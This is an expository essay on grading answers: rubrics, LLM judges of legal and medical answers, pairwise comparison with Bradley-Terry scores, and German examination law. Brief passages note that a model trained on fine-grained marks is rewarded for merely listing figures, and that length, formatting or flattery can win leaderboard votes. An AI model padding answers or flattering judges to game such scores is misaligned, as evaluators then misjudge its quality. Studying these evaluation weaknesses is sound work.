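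Nagl says the examiner must give the two paths comparable chances to earn points, even if one is shorter. The examiner might make the argument against a contract worth more than 4 points if it takes more work. Some tasks avoid the problem by requiring an auxiliary opinion, in which candidates go on to discuss B as if A had come out the other way. Both candidates can then earn the same ten points.

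If the candidate's answer to A is wrong, she loses points on A. Later reasoning that is wrong only because of that answer is a *follow-on error*, and German courts don't let examiners penalise the same mistake twice. Any new mistake in B counts separately. The examiner may still decide how heavily to weigh the original mistake.

The bridge rubric works the same way for Z. Z loses two points for misreading the table but keeps the two points for its recommendation, because the recommendation follows from the misread figure. Grading this way is fair to a student but doesn't help the council.

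Nagl found no study that had tested an automatic grader of legal answers on alternative paths or follow-on errors. In BenGER, however, the points on which the judge disagreed most with people included presentation and results reached by a different path from the reference solution's.

### Evidence that rubrics help

Rubrics make human graders agree more. Nagl cites a 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby, which found the largest benefit when rubrics are analytic and task-specific and come with examples or training. Nagl also cites research showing that graders who share a rubric still differ in severity and interpret its criteria differently.

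Strecker, Hähnchen and colleagues (2025), in *KI-Unterstützung und Rohpunkteschemata*, tested this in a German experiment by giving 16 scripts from a mock administrative law exam to 14 paid graders. Six graders had only an outline of the solution. The other eight also had a scheme with points for each part of the solution and a table for converting the points into a grade. According to Nagl, the spread of grades on the 18-point scale was 5.25 points without the scheme and 2.94 with it. Some of this reduction may come from the conversion table, which fixed how many points a pass required, rather than from better agreement about the answers.

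LLM judges can benefit too, depending on the model. In GradeLegal, a 2026 study by Abdullah Al Zubaer and colleagues that Nagl describes, GPT-5 graded German law scripts, including the same 16. The grading scheme improved its agreement with human graders more than a sample solution did, and having both improved it most. With both, weighted kappa was .60 in criminal law and .91 in public law, up from .31 and .58 with neither. But the same additions made GPT-5.1 agree less with the human graders.

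HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark for answers to health questions, provides some of the best evidence that a judge can apply single criteria. Nagl reports that on 34 criteria about which physicians had reached a consensus, GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports the verdicts on individual criteria, but doesn't show that the criteria cover everything that makes medical advice good or that adding up the verdicts gives the right total.

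*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research institute RAND, compared five ways of grading with an LLM, using student essays, two sets of biology tasks, and replies to harmful requests. The simplest method, which gave the judge the whole rubric and asked for one score, worked best. Its average error, as a share of the scale, was 9 to 25 percentage points lower than that of the baseline judges. Splitting the rubric into smaller criteria and then combining the scores was consistently worse than using simpler methods.

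The reduction in error mainly shows that some models apply a rubric better than others. The baseline judges were different models, either small or specially trained for grading, and they also had the rubric, so the reduction doesn't measure the benefit of having one.

The result on splitting is more informative, but it also has limits. Dev and colleagues used one model to split the rubrics into criteria, then fitted the weights to answers written by another model. Criteria and weights from an expert might have done better. The experts also graded the student essays holistically, so the method had to reproduce grades that weren't based on separate criteria.

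### A fixed rubric and different judges

If a rubric contains the standard, who applies it should matter little. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, tested this on 24 questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two AI models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, wrote answers. The same six configurations then graded all the answers three times. Lin added an empty answer sheet, which always got zero, and a sheet of official answers, which averaged 99% of full marks.

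Differences between the answers explained 95.6% of the variance in scores, while differences between the judges explained only 0.2%. With more reasoning effort, one model's answers scored 14 percentage points higher, but the scores that either model gave as a judge hardly changed. Six configurations that cost more gave nearly the same scores as the cheap ones.

Lin counts the official answer as part of the rubric, and it turned out to do most of the work. On twelve of the questions, Lin first removed the criteria and then the official answers as well:

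| What the judges had | Intraclass correlation between judges |
|---|---|
| Full rubric | .880 |
| Official answer, no criteria | .888 |
| Neither | .628 |

Without the official answers, the judges also gave higher scores, and reasoning effort began to matter again. They could still tell good answers from bad on a mathematics question, presumably because they could solve it themselves. On questions where they needed the official answer, the differences between the scores shrank to about a third of their earlier size.

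So the study is most informative about questions that have an official answer, many of which were short. The essays had no official answer, and the judges scored all six writers within 4% of full marks of each other, even with a 26-level rubric. No person graded the answers, so Lin can't tell whether the essays were equally good or the judges were unable to see the difference. The title's claim that grading doesn't need intelligence is plausible when an expert has already written down the right answer, but it has little support for answers like Y, where the grader has to recognise a good answer that nobody wrote down.

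### High marks for failed judgments

A Polish experiment shows how badly a judge can go wrong even with official criteria. The National Appeal Chamber decides disputes about public contracts in Poland, and candidates for membership have to write a judgment in a practice case. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, entered three AI models under the same time limits as the human candidates. The official committee marked the results. GPT-4o marked them too, using criteria from the committee's own documents:

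| Criterion | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Use of legal provisions | 30 |
| Analysis of the facts | 30 |
| Construction of the judgment | 20 |
| Wording of the ruling | 10 |
| Legal language | 5 |
| Vocabulary | 2 |
| Clarity and conciseness | 2 |
| General style | 1 |

GPT-4o gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points. According to Nagl, the committee gave them 8 to 37 and failed all three for fundamental errors. Nagl adds that GPT-4o had the correct legal analysis as well as the criteria.

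A judgment with a score of 85 must have received at least 45 of the 60 points for law and facts, because all the other criteria add up to 40. GPT-4o therefore rated the legal reasoning well, and the score can't be explained only by good form making up for bad law in the total, as with Z. Karp and colleagues list invented content, wrong citations and weak arguments among the models' faults, and the first two criteria should have caught these. A rule about disqualifying errors would have helped only if the judge had detected the errors, and nobody has tested whether it would.

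The experiment tested only one judge, now an old model, on three judgments. The committee may also have known that machines had written the judgments, though this would hardly explain a gap of at least 48 points. The result shows that a judge given official criteria and a correct solution can still get the grade badly wrong, but it doesn't justify the paper's title. Lin's judges had similar help and did much better at recognising official answers, but most of those answers were far shorter than a court judgment.

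### Agreement from smaller criteria

Rubric writers often try to prevent such errors by replacing broad criteria with many small yes-or-no items. Graders agree more on these items. Experts agree almost perfectly on some sets that Nagl describes, and agreement tends to fall when graders can give partial credit.

Some of this agreement comes from throwing information away. Suppose two graders score three answers out of ten. One gives them 2, 5 and 9, and the other gives them 3, 6 and 10. They never give the same score, but they rank the answers in the same order and both put the third four points above the second. If they judge only whether each answer deserves at least 5, they agree every time, but the difference between the second and third answers is lost. Lin makes a similar point about questions with only two score levels, where the judges' intraclass correlation was .98 but their agreement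 was largely automatic.

Small items can also fail to test what the original criterion was meant to test. The examiner could divide "traffic" into four items: the 600 vehicles on the old bridge, the 500 upstream, the total of 1,100 and the upstream capacity of 1,400. Graders would rarely disagree about whether an answer mentions these numbers. But an answer that listed all four and concluded that the town needs a bigger bridge would get the same marks as Y. Developers who train a model on these marks will reward it for listing the numbers.

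Splitting criteria can unintentionally change their weights. Suppose the examiner also divides each of the two cost criteria into four items, for the price, the expected life, the division and the result, and gives every item one point. The cost criteria are now worth eight points in total, while the recommendation is still worth one or two. Arithmetic gains weight because it is easy to break into pieces that graders can check.

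Clearer criteria may not make LLM judges grade more like people, either. Nagl cites work by Sangdo Han and Moonsoo Kim (2026) in which clarifying a rubric made LLM judges agree more with each other but not with human graders.

Nagl still prefers yes-or-no criteria for most steps, but says that graders should divide a step more or less finely depending on what it tests. Graders should also be able to record that an item doesn't apply or they are uncertain. Z got 0 for the cost of repair because its author misread the table, while Y got 0 because its author didn't need the figure. If the rubric had a separate entry for "not applicable", the examiner could see that Y's author hadn't made a mistake.

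## Comparing answers instead of scoring them

A grader who doesn't know how many points an answer deserves may still be sure that it is better than another one. In *pairwise comparison*, graders choose the better answer in each of many pairs, and a statistical model turns their choices into a ranking or a set of scores. Nobody has to list the criteria first, so an answer like Y can win because a grader sees that it is good advice.

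### Thurstone's idea

The method goes back to Louis Thurstone, an American psychologist who published his "law of comparative judgment" in 1927. He assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies from one occasion to the next, and that people choose whichever of two things makes the stronger impression at the time. Choices will be split when two things are nearly equal and become more uniform as the gap between them grows, so the share of people who prefer one to the other indicates how far apart the two are.

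Jones and Davies (2023), in *Comparative judgement in education research*, credit Thurstone with the assumption that people are consistent when they compare two things but not when they judge one thing alone. In their example, people give different estimates of a single object's weight but agree on which of two objects is heavier. The 96 guesses of Edgeworth's weight varied widely, but most of the people who made them could presumably have said whether he was heavier than the man next to him.

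Comparison also makes a judge's strictness irrelevant. A lenient judge may think two essays are good and a strict one may think both are bad, but they can still agree on which is better. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool* (Kimbell, 2021) reports that the British assessment researcher Alastair Pollitt made this argument in 2004. In generalizability theory's terms, comparison removes the variance due to graders but not the interaction between answers and graders, so a teacher and an engineer will still choose differently between X and Y.

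Comparing answers also doesn't remove errors that most judges share. If Edgeworth had asked whether a sovereign was heavier than 20 five-pound notes, most people would have wrongly said yes.

### From choices to scores

The usual way to turn choices into scores is the *Bradley-Terry model*, published in 1952. If answers A and B have scores a and b,

probability that A beats B = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b)).

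This is Rasch's formula with the other answer's score in place of the question's difficulty. Only the difference between the scores matters.

Suppose X beats Y in 73% of comparisons. The odds are 73 to 27, or about 2.7 to 1, so X's score is one unit higher than Y's. If Y also beats Z in 73% of comparisons, X is two units above Z. Multiplying the odds gives about 7.3 to 1, so X should beat Z in about 88% of comparisons.

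The method needs fewer comparisons because the model can predict this result without anyone comparing X with Z. But some judges should compare them anyway, to test the prediction. If X won only 60 out of 100 comparisons with Z, the difference from the prediction would be unlikely to be due to luck, and no three scores on a single scale would reproduce the results. A cycle like the one among P, Q and R is an extreme case of this.

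A single scale can also fail when the panel has two standards. In the bridge example, the teacher ranked the answers X, Z, Y and the engineer ranked them Y, X, Z. Suppose half of a large panel judges like the teacher and half like the engineer, and both halves compare each pair equally often.

| Comparison | Actual wins for the first answer | Wins predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
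| X against Y | 50% | 68% |
| Y against Z | 50% | 68% |
| X against Z | 100% | 82% |

Half the judges prefer X to Y and half prefer Y to X, but the model gives X a much higher score because every judge prefers X to Z and only half prefer Y to Z. Without Z, X and Y would have the same score.

The best-fitting scores are those that make the observed choices most probable. A simpler method is to count each answer's wins. Jones (2025), in *Comparative judgement without the fancy statistics*, reanalysed published studies and found that these raw scores were less reliable and valid than fitted ones in only about a fifth of cases.

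### Comparative judgement in schools

Schools and examination boards call the method *comparative judgement*. Someone scans the scripts and removes the names. A judge, usually a teacher, then sees two scripts on a screen, chooses the better one (the better piece of writing, for example), and moves on to the next pair. Judges need little or no training. When they have finished, the software fits the Bradley-Terry model to their decisions and gives each script a score and a standard error, which indicates how precise the score is. Someone still has to decide which scores earn which grades.

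A class of 30 has 435 possible pairs of answers and a year group of 300 has 44,850, so judges usually see only a sample. In *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 sets of comparisons from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per answer are generally enough.

The most common measure of reliability is *scale separation reliability*, the estimated share of the variance in scores that is not error:

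SSR = (variance of the scores − mean squared standard error) / variance of the scores.

Kimbell describes a trial at Goldsmiths, University of London, in which 28 judges made 3,416 comparisons of 357 design portfolios, covering less than 6% of the possible pairs. The scores had a standard deviation of almost 3 and a typical error of 0.67. Scale separation reliability (SSR), the share of the variance in scores that is not due to error, was therefore about (9 − 0.45) / 9, or .95.

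A reliability of .95 is very high for school portfolios, but much of it may come from repetition, since each portfolio took part in about 19 comparisons. If 19 markers scored every portfolio in the ordinary way, and any two markers' scores correlated at only .50, their mean scores would also have a reliability of .95 by the Spearman-Brown formula. A fair test would give comparing and scoring the same amount of the graders' time.

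### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing an excellent essay with a very poor one adds little information to the model because the result is predictable. A comparison is most informative when either answer could win, so *adaptive pairing* uses the results so far to choose the next pairs.

In the Goldsmiths trial, the software paired the portfolios at random in the first round. In the next three, it matched portfolios with the same number of wins, as in a Swiss chess tournament. From the fifth round on, it used scores re-estimated after every round to choose pairs about 0.67 units apart, so that the better portfolio had odds of about 2 to 1 of winning. The judging ended after 17 rounds.

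Tom Bramley, a researcher at the examinations organisation Cambridge Assessment, suspected that adaptive pairing made results look more reliable than they were. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can produce a scale separation reliability (SSR) above .8 even from random data.

To see how this could happen, suppose every judge decides by tossing a coin. After four rounds, about one essay in 16 has won every time, and its later wins were against essays that had also won all their earlier comparisons. The model counts these as wins over strong opponents and gives the essay a high score. The essay then mostly meets others with high scores, so hardly anyone compares it with the unlucky essays at the bottom. With random pairing, it would soon meet some of those unlucky essays and lose half the time.

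Bramley and his colleague Sylvia Vitello then tested both kinds of pairing on real work. According to *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking*, they used 150 essays from a 2014 GCSE paper, an exam English pupils take at 16, and a separate set of examiners for each method. They estimated the inflation using a subset of essays in which each essay was compared with every other. The table compares their results with three exercises that Kimbell reports, in which two teams judged the same work.

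| Work | Pairing | Reported SSR | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, two exercises | Adaptive | About .90 | Two teams' results correlated at .86 and .87 |
| International Baccalaureate essays | Adaptive | .95 | Two teams' results correlated at .64 |
| GCSE essays | Adaptive | .97 | .84 after correction for inflation |
| GCSE essays | Random | .72 | |

The corrected figure of .84 is still higher than .72, so adaptive pairing may have helped. But the scores from random pairing correlated slightly better with other information about the candidates, so they were probably no less valid.

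*Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024) warns that biased scores can also change the order of the answers, and that the usual statistical corrections don't fully account for adaptive pairing. The software's developers responded by pairing less similar scripts. According to Kimbell, Bramley agreed that a gap of 1.5 units and at least 15 rounds of judging would remove the inflation, but still asked whether adaptive pairing was worth the trouble. Jones and Davies recommend random pairing. As a safeguard, Kinnear and colleagues suggest requiring an SSR of .8 instead of the usual .7.

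According to Kelly, Richardson and Isaacs (2022), in *Critiquing the rationales for using comparative judgement*, high-stakes use of comparative judgement has outpaced the research on it. In particular, few studies have had the same experts use both rubrics and comparisons on the same tasks.

### Attorneys who used both methods

*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen et al., 2026) did this with 30 legal tasks from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One task was to draft questions for a first client interview, and another was to find the contract clauses that a takeover would trigger. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote answers at three levels. The instructions for each level were identical except that they asked for an "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" answer on six qualities, such as precision and depth of analysis.

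The 51 practising attorneys who judged the answers had a median of ten years' experience. On one task, an attorney scored an answer from each level with Harvey's rubric for that task. On the next, the attorney compared the three possible pairs of answers and had to pick a winner in each. The attorneys produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order, averaged over tasks | .908 | .150 |
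| Share of individual judgements that matched the intended order | .669 | .542 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

For rubrics, the second row counts how often the answer from the higher level got the higher score, with a tie counting as half.

The first two rows differ so much because the rank correlation pools the judgements of all the attorneys who worked on a task. Each task had about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels. If each comparison matched the intended order with a probability of .669, independently of the others, a majority of 17 would match it about 93% of the time. The pooled comparisons actually matched the intended order 91% of the time, so a panel can order two levels very well even though its members often reverse them.

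The pooled rubric scores matched the intended order only 57% of the time. Adding more attorneys would not help much if the rubrics don't give higher-level answers more points on average.

The rank correlation also makes the gap look bigger because it ranks only three levels. Swapping two neighbouring levels lowers the correlation from 1 to .5, and random orders average 0. A firm that wants to know which of three AI systems writes the best memos can collect hundreds of comparisons, so the first row applies. The .669 matters more for a partner choosing between two drafts by herself.

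### Whether the intended order was the right one

These results measure how well the attorneys recovered the levels in the instructions, but a model asked for an intermediate answer may not write a worse one. An attorney with over 30 years' experience found the differences realistic, but GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent answer to the good one in only 69 of 100 test pairs. Attorneys who chose the answer from the lower level may sometimes have been right.

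Length is a bigger problem. The higher-level answer was longer in 99.3% of the comparisons, so a program that simply picked the longer answer would have recovered the intended order far more often than any attorney did.

To test the effect of length, 12 of the attorneys returned to judge 300 pairs in which Claude had rewritten the lower-level answer to be longer than the excellent one. The excellent answers had won 70.3% of the original comparisons. Now they won only 43.7%. Yang, Chen and colleagues split the original advantage into a part Q that stays the same and a part L that changes sign when the other answer is longer:

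0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437 give L = 0.133 and Q = 0.070.

On these assumptions, length accounts for about two-thirds of the advantage, and an excellent answer would win only 57% of comparisons with a lower-level answer of the same length. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 63%.

This result makes the .908 much weaker evidence that comparisons detect quality. It doesn't prove that the attorneys were biased, because a longer legal analysis may cover more exceptions, and Claude may have improved the lower-level answers when it lengthened them.

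The rubrics may also have been a weak baseline, and better ones might have done better. Legal experts wrote them and other experts reviewed them, but nobody had shown that they could separate these three levels. When two answers from different levels were scored on the same criterion, they got equal points about three-quarters of the time.

The study also changed two things at once. The attorneys who compared answers judged them relative to each other and were free to judge each one as a whole. A third group that gave each answer a single holistic score would have shown which change helped.

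All eight LLM judges that Yang, Chen and colleagues tested also matched the intended order better when comparing answers than when using rubrics. Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89% of comparisons, while the attorneys matched it in 67%. This could be because the model is a better judge, because it favours longer answers more strongly, or because a related model wrote the answers, which helps it recognise the levels.

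### Law professors and AI tutors

*Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026) also used comparisons, to test whether AI systems can answer law students' questions as well as their teachers do. Sixteen American professors of contract law answered 40 questions of the kind students ask after class, and two Google systems, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, answered the same questions. The professors then made 2,918 comparisons, choosing the answer they would rather give a student without knowing who had written it.

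The professors preferred the AI answer to a colleague's about 75% of the time, and every professor chose the AI answers more often than not. But the professors had been asked to spend no more than three minutes on each answer and to avoid research, so the study doesn't compare the AI systems with the best answers professors can write.

Salinas and colleagues also tested whether style explained the result. For each answer they measured seven features, including length, readability, structure and confident tone, which a program can compute without understanding the answer. They fitted a model that predicted each choice from how the two answers differed on these features. Longer answers were more likely to win, although the researchers had told the AI systems to write about as much as the professors. An answer one standard deviation longer had nearly twice the odds of winning, other features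 being equal. But the AI answers won more often than the model predicted, especially where their predicted chances were lowest.

So the measured features don't fully explain the preference. The rest could come from better content or from an aspect of style that nobody measured. The attorneys' follow-up test was more direct in one way, because it changed the length of the answers instead of relying on existing differences.

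The study also concludes that the professors shared a professional standard, but the evidence for this is weaker. It compares their agreement with the lowest level mathematically possible given how often they chose the AI answer, but chance would produce more agreement than that. Two professors who each chose Gemini's answer 76% of the time, regardless of content, would agree in 0.76² + 0.24², or about 64%, of comparisons. The observed agreement was about 65% to 68% on three of the four types of question, and was clearly higher only on policy questions, at about 77%.

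### Leaderboards built on users' preferences

Public leaderboards rank AI models by asking anyone who visits the site to compare answers. On Chatbot Arena, the best-known one, a visitor enters a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for one. The operators fit a Bradley-Terry model to the votes and rank the AI models by the resulting scores. Visitors may not know enough to check the replies, so a long, neatly formatted reply can win without being better.

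In 2024 the operators introduced a correction called *style control*, and in 2025 they made it the default. It adds terms for style to the model:

log of the odds that A beats B = (a − b) + c₁ × difference in length + c₂ × difference in formatting.

In practice, the formula has separate terms for headings, lists and bold text. The ranking uses only the scores a and b, so a model gets no credit for votes that length and formatting predict. This makes padding less rewarding, but it can also penalise a model whose replies are longer because they contain more information. The formula does not adjust for other ways of pleasing visitors, such as flattery.

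### Missing reasons

A student who learns only that her essay lost 12 of 19 comparisons doesn't know how to improve it. She also can't easily appeal, because she has no marks on individual criteria to dispute. A rubric helps with both problems, although the teacher may have adjusted the marks to fit a grade already chosen.

One remedy is to ask judges for a reason with each choice. Many platforms let them leave a comment, but commenting slows the method down. The law professors needed about 45 seconds per comparison in early tests, and their instructions asked them to comment only sparingly. After the judging, researchers can also look for features of the answers that predict the scores. Jones and Davies describe a study that did this with written explanations of mathematical proof. This can show what the judges tended to reward, but not why a particular answer lost.

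Reasons would also help interpret disagreement. Software can flag judges whose choices often contradict the final scores, and some researchers remove those judges. But the flag doesn't show whether a judge was careless or applied a different, defensible standard, as Examiner A did in the Thai bar study. Jones and Davies rarely find such statistics informative and advise against reporting them.

### Pass marks and changing pools

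A comparison shows which answer is better, but not whether either is good enough. Even if every applicant for a licence is incompetent, one of them will still rank first. To address this, judges can make an absolute judgement alongside the comparison. The law professors' study partly avoided the problem this way, by letting judges flag any answer that would harm a student's learning, whether or not it won. They flagged 3.5% of the AI answers and 12.1% of the professors' answers.

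The scores also depend on the other answers in the pool. The software usually sets the average score to zero, so the same essay gets a lower score in a strong year than in a weak one. A university that compares applicants from two years needs grades that don't shift this way.

Examiners can solve both problems with *anchor answers*, whose standard they already know. In one study that Jones and Davies cite, researchers in New Zealand added scripts from the official grade boundaries to the pool. If the script at the pass boundary has a score of 0.5, an essay with a score of 1.5 should beat it in 73% of comparisons and is probably a pass. An essay at 0.6 is too close to the boundary to classify unless the standard errors are very small. Examiners can also put the same anchors in next year's pool to link the two sets of scores.

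Examiners still have to make an absolute judgement of what the anchors are worth. But there are only a few of these scripts, so examiners can spend more time on each than they could if they had to judge a whole year's work this way.

Anchors link two pools reliably only if a single scale fits the judges' choices. On the panel of teachers and engineers, X and Y tied until Z joined the pool. If the examiners used Z as an anchor, X would score higher than Y, although the panel was evenly split between them. An anchor that the engineers ranked just below Y and the teachers ranked last would put Y ahead instead.

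## Judging in words and by questioning the respondent

The town's engineer has to tell the council what to do about the bridge, so she doesn't need a score for each answer. She might write: "Follow Y if the junctions upstream can take another 600 vehicles an hour. If they can't, repair the bridge, as X recommends. Ignore Z, whose author mistook the guarantee for the expected life." This is a *written judgement*, a reasoned reading of the whole answer that may end in a decision without a score. It gives the condition on which the choice between X and Y depends, which a score or a ranking can't do.

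Judges and journal referees have always given their assessments in words and questioned the people they assess. But without scores to compare, it is harder to tell whether such an assessment is good.

### Moss and Mislevy on validity without reliability

Testers usually justify a grade by showing that readers who worked independently, and knew little about the respondent, gave similar scores. In *Can There Be Validity Without Reliability?* (1994), Pamela Moss argued that this is only one way to justify a conclusion. She took another from hermeneutics, the theory of interpretation, which grew out of the study of texts such as scripture and statutes. Interpreters read each part of a text in light of the whole and revise their view of the whole when a part doesn't fit. In this kind of assessment, readers who know the context consider all the evidence about a person together, propose an interpretation,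 look for evidence against it and debate it with one another.

University departments already choose new colleagues roughly like this. Members of a hiring committee read the whole file and argue about it, rather than scoring each article without knowing who wrote it and adding up the points. Someone who knows the field may explain why an article that looked slight is important. If two members disagree at first, they have a reason to reread the file. Moss thought consistency between independent scores should be optional, not abolished.

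Her argument is strongest when one reader knows something the others don't. If three people grade Y independently and only the engineer knows the roads, the other two will outvote her, but in a discussion she can tell them about the junctions.

Some examiners took up the idea. Matters, Pitman and O'Brien (1998) worked for the board that ran senior school assessment in Queensland. In *Validity and reliability in educational assessment and testing*, they wanted to keep standardised testing but give judgement in context a larger role. *Theory Under Construction*, a chapter on writing assessment theory, describes a college programme in which groups of three teachers agreed the final verdict on students' portfolios through discussion. It also reports the writing scholar Brian Huot's objection to treating reliability as fairness, since graders can be consistently unfair. But the chapter concludes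 that Moss's alternative had not changed mainstream testing, where reliability was still a precondition of validity.

The measurement specialist Robert Mislevy replied to Moss within the year in *Can There Be Reliability Without "Reliability"?* (1994). He agrees with her if "reliability" means only a particular statistic, such as the correlation between two raters, which suits some problems and not others. But if reliability means that the evidence is credible enough to support the conclusion, he thinks validity requires it. Evidence can be mistaken, misleading, unrepresentative or even fraudulent, so people who accept it uncritically can reach the right conclusion only by luck.

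Suppose all five members of the hiring committee read the same three articles and agree, after a long debate, that the candidate is brilliant. Those may be the candidate's only good articles, or a co-author may have written them. More debate about the same file won't reveal either problem. Moss could answer that a good committee would ask for more evidence, which Mislevy would want too.

They still differ over what would show that the committee's conclusion is credible. Moss relies mainly on the readers' knowledge and on how well they test their interpretation against the evidence and each other's views. Mislevy thinks it is still fair to ask how easily other evidence or other readers could have led to a different conclusion.

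Giving the same file to two committees tests whether they reach the same decision, without asking anyone for a score. The machine learning conference NIPS did something close to this in 2014, when two committees separately reviewed 166 submitted papers. They reached different decisions on 43 of them, or 26%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at about the same rate of 22.5%, would have differed on about 35%. The reviewers also gave scores, so this wasn't a pure test of judgement in words. Still, it shows that expert discussion doesn't guarantee that another group of experts would decide the same way, and someone who relies on a committee's debate should want to know how often another committee would agree.

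### Ratings and interpretations of teaching

Ginette Delandshere and Anthony Petrosky encountered this problem while helping design an assessment of experienced English teachers for an American certification board. The evidence included videos of lessons and the teachers' own commentaries. Guided by a set of questions, assessors wrote interpretations of what each teacher had done, and performances also received numerical ratings.

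In *Capturing Teachers' Knowledge*, Delandshere and Petrosky (1994) argue that this kind of knowledge is created in discourse, so assessors can't avoid interpreting it. They add that every assessment system belongs to an ideology, which here includes a view of good teaching, and they discuss framing interpretations within that view. The bridge graders would have to do something similar. The teacher and the engineer could write compatible judgements of Y if each first stated what the answer was for.

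Delandshere and Petrosky compared the ratings with the written interpretations and concluded that the numbers represented complex performances poorly. For example, one teacher may ask excellent questions but ignore the replies, while another listens well but never presses a student to go further. Both might get a 2 for leading discussions, although they need different advice.

The board still had to decide whom to certify, and a rich interpretation doesn't determine the cutoff. A detailed description also contains more claims than a number does, so it can be wrong in more ways.

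### How to check a written judgement

Only some of a grader's reasons can be checked. If she writes that Z's author used 15 years as the life of the repair, anyone can compare the answer with the cost table, but a colleague can only agree or disagree with a comment that Z "lacks depth".

Tying each reason to a passage helps, but less than one might hope. Nagl distinguishes three questions about a quoted passage: whether it is in the answer, whether it means in context what the grader takes it to mean, and whether it justifies the credit. A program can settle only the first. A law student may state a rule just to reject it, and quoting only that sentence would make her seem to accept it. Omissions are harder still, because there is no passage to quote.

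A written decision can also record dissent. On the disputed Thai bar answers, the mean score matched no examiner's view. A short report could have recorded that the examiners split two to one over the missing citation, which would have shown the candidate what to contest and the bar council which rule to clarify.

A second reader provides another check if she forms her own view first. Nagl recommends the same order when an examiner works with a grade proposed by an AI system. German law permits second examiners to see the earlier grade and comments. According to Rozek (2023), in *Prüfungsrecht als konkretisiertes Verfassungsrecht*, a second examiner who agrees entirely may simply write "einverstanden" ("agreed"). That saves time, but no one can tell from the word how carefully she read the script.

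### Reasons and objections in German law

Germany has unusually detailed rules on how candidates can challenge an examiner's judgement, because failing an examination can keep someone out of a profession and the constitution protects the free choice of occupation. Since 1991 the courts have fully checked whether an examiner wrongly rejected a defensible answer, with the help of experts if necessary. They mostly let examiners decide how persuasive an argument was, how hard the question was and how much a mistake should count. Rozek explains that a court that regraded one script would have to invent its own standards, and the candidate who sued would be the only one judged by them.

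To make up for this limited review, candidates have a right to reasons and to reconsideration. The examiners must disclose the considerations that decided the grade, though they needn't justify every point. After an oral examination, candidates receive written reasons only if they ask for them. A useful check also requires a record of the questions, the course of the examination, and the strengths and weaknesses the examiners saw.

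The candidate can then object to particular judgements. Calling the marking too strict isn't enough, but the courts don't require much more detail than that. Each of the original examiners must independently reconsider the disputed judgements, using the same standards they applied to the other candidates, and explain whether they stand by those judgements. As a rule, the grade can't go down.

In *Überdenkensverfahren bei mündlichen berufsbezogenen Abschlussprüfungen* (2019), the Federal Administrative Court (BVerwG) ruled that giving reasons for a grade is not enough. A student had failed an oral exam in interpreting from English into German on the last permitted attempt. According to the student, the examiners named three mistakes right after the exam, but their written reasons listed many more and mentioned no strengths. The student also objected that the standard was excessive and the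 topic, electric transport, was too hard. The university rejected these objections without asking all four examiners to respond.

The lower courts accepted this because they thought the written reasons had already dealt with the student's points. BVerwG disagreed because reasons enable a candidate to object, and the examiners have something to reconsider only after the objection. By then more than six years had passed and one examiner could remember the examination only incompletely, so the university had to hold the examination again. If the examination had been written, the examiners could have reread the script.

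The court also held that the rules must fix in advance the number of examiners and how they resolve disagreements. The same opinions can lead to different grades depending on whether the examiners use a casting vote, a majority decision or an average, so nobody should choose the method after seeing the opinions.

Reconsideration can also show how small the difference between two scores is. Morgenroth (2025), in *Globales statt konkretes Überdenken*, describes a trainee lawyer whose eight papers earned 27 points in 2019, an average of 3.375. Admission to the oral examination required 3.5. After the candidate objected, both examiners raised a criminal law paper from 6 points to 7, which brought the average to exactly 3.5. The examination office then told the examiners they could reconsider only the specific objections, not the paper as a whole, and both went back to 6.

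The courts restored the 7. The court that first heard the case reasoned that an examiner's standards very often leave a range of at least one point when applied to such a complex paper. If 6 and 7 were both defensible, the candidate's chance of continuing depended on a choice that the examiners' standards did not settle. In that case, reconsideration also favours people who complain, since they get a second chance at the higher grade with little risk of a lower one. Morgenroth suggests that this risk may grow now that examiners can reweigh the whole paper.

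Rozek notes that the law doesn't guarantee a correct result even after reconsideration. This reconsideration also differs from Moss's proposal because each examiner does it alone. That keeps a junior examiner from deferring to a senior one, but gives her less chance to learn what her colleague noticed.

### Follow-up questions

An objection lets the respondent reply after the grader has reached a verdict. In an oral examination, the grader can ask questions before she decides. A good question gives her new evidence about the respondent, which she can't get by rereading an essay.

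The examiner can't tell from X alone whether the person who wrote it understands the method or has only memorised it. Suppose the examiner then tells that person that the town will close this road in 20 years whatever happens to the bridge. Someone who has only memorised the method will still divide £12 million by 60, but someone who understands it will see that neither option can now be used for more than 20 years, so the repair costs £200,000 a year and the new bridge £600,000.

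The examiner might ask the respondent who wrote Z how long the repair would last. If she looks at the table, says 25 years and changes her recommendation, she made a slip. If she insists that a bridge is worthless once its guarantee expires, she has misunderstood the problem. The examiner could ask the respondent who wrote Y how far an ambulance would have to go, to find out whether he thought carefully about the detour or only noticed that 600 and 500 add up to less than 1,400.

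The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget turned this kind of questioning into a research method in the 1920s. He had worked on standardised intelligence tests in Paris and found the children's wrong answers more interesting than their scores. In his *clinical interview*, named after the way psychiatrists question patients, the interviewer starts with a set task and bases each further question on what the child has just said.

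In a well-known task from his later research, a child agrees that two identical glasses hold the same amount of liquid. The interviewer pours the liquid from one into a taller, narrower glass and asks whether the amounts are still equal. If the child says yes, the interviewer asks why, and may add that another child thought the tall glass had more. A child who replies that nobody added anything and sticks to this answer probably understands more than one who immediately gives in.

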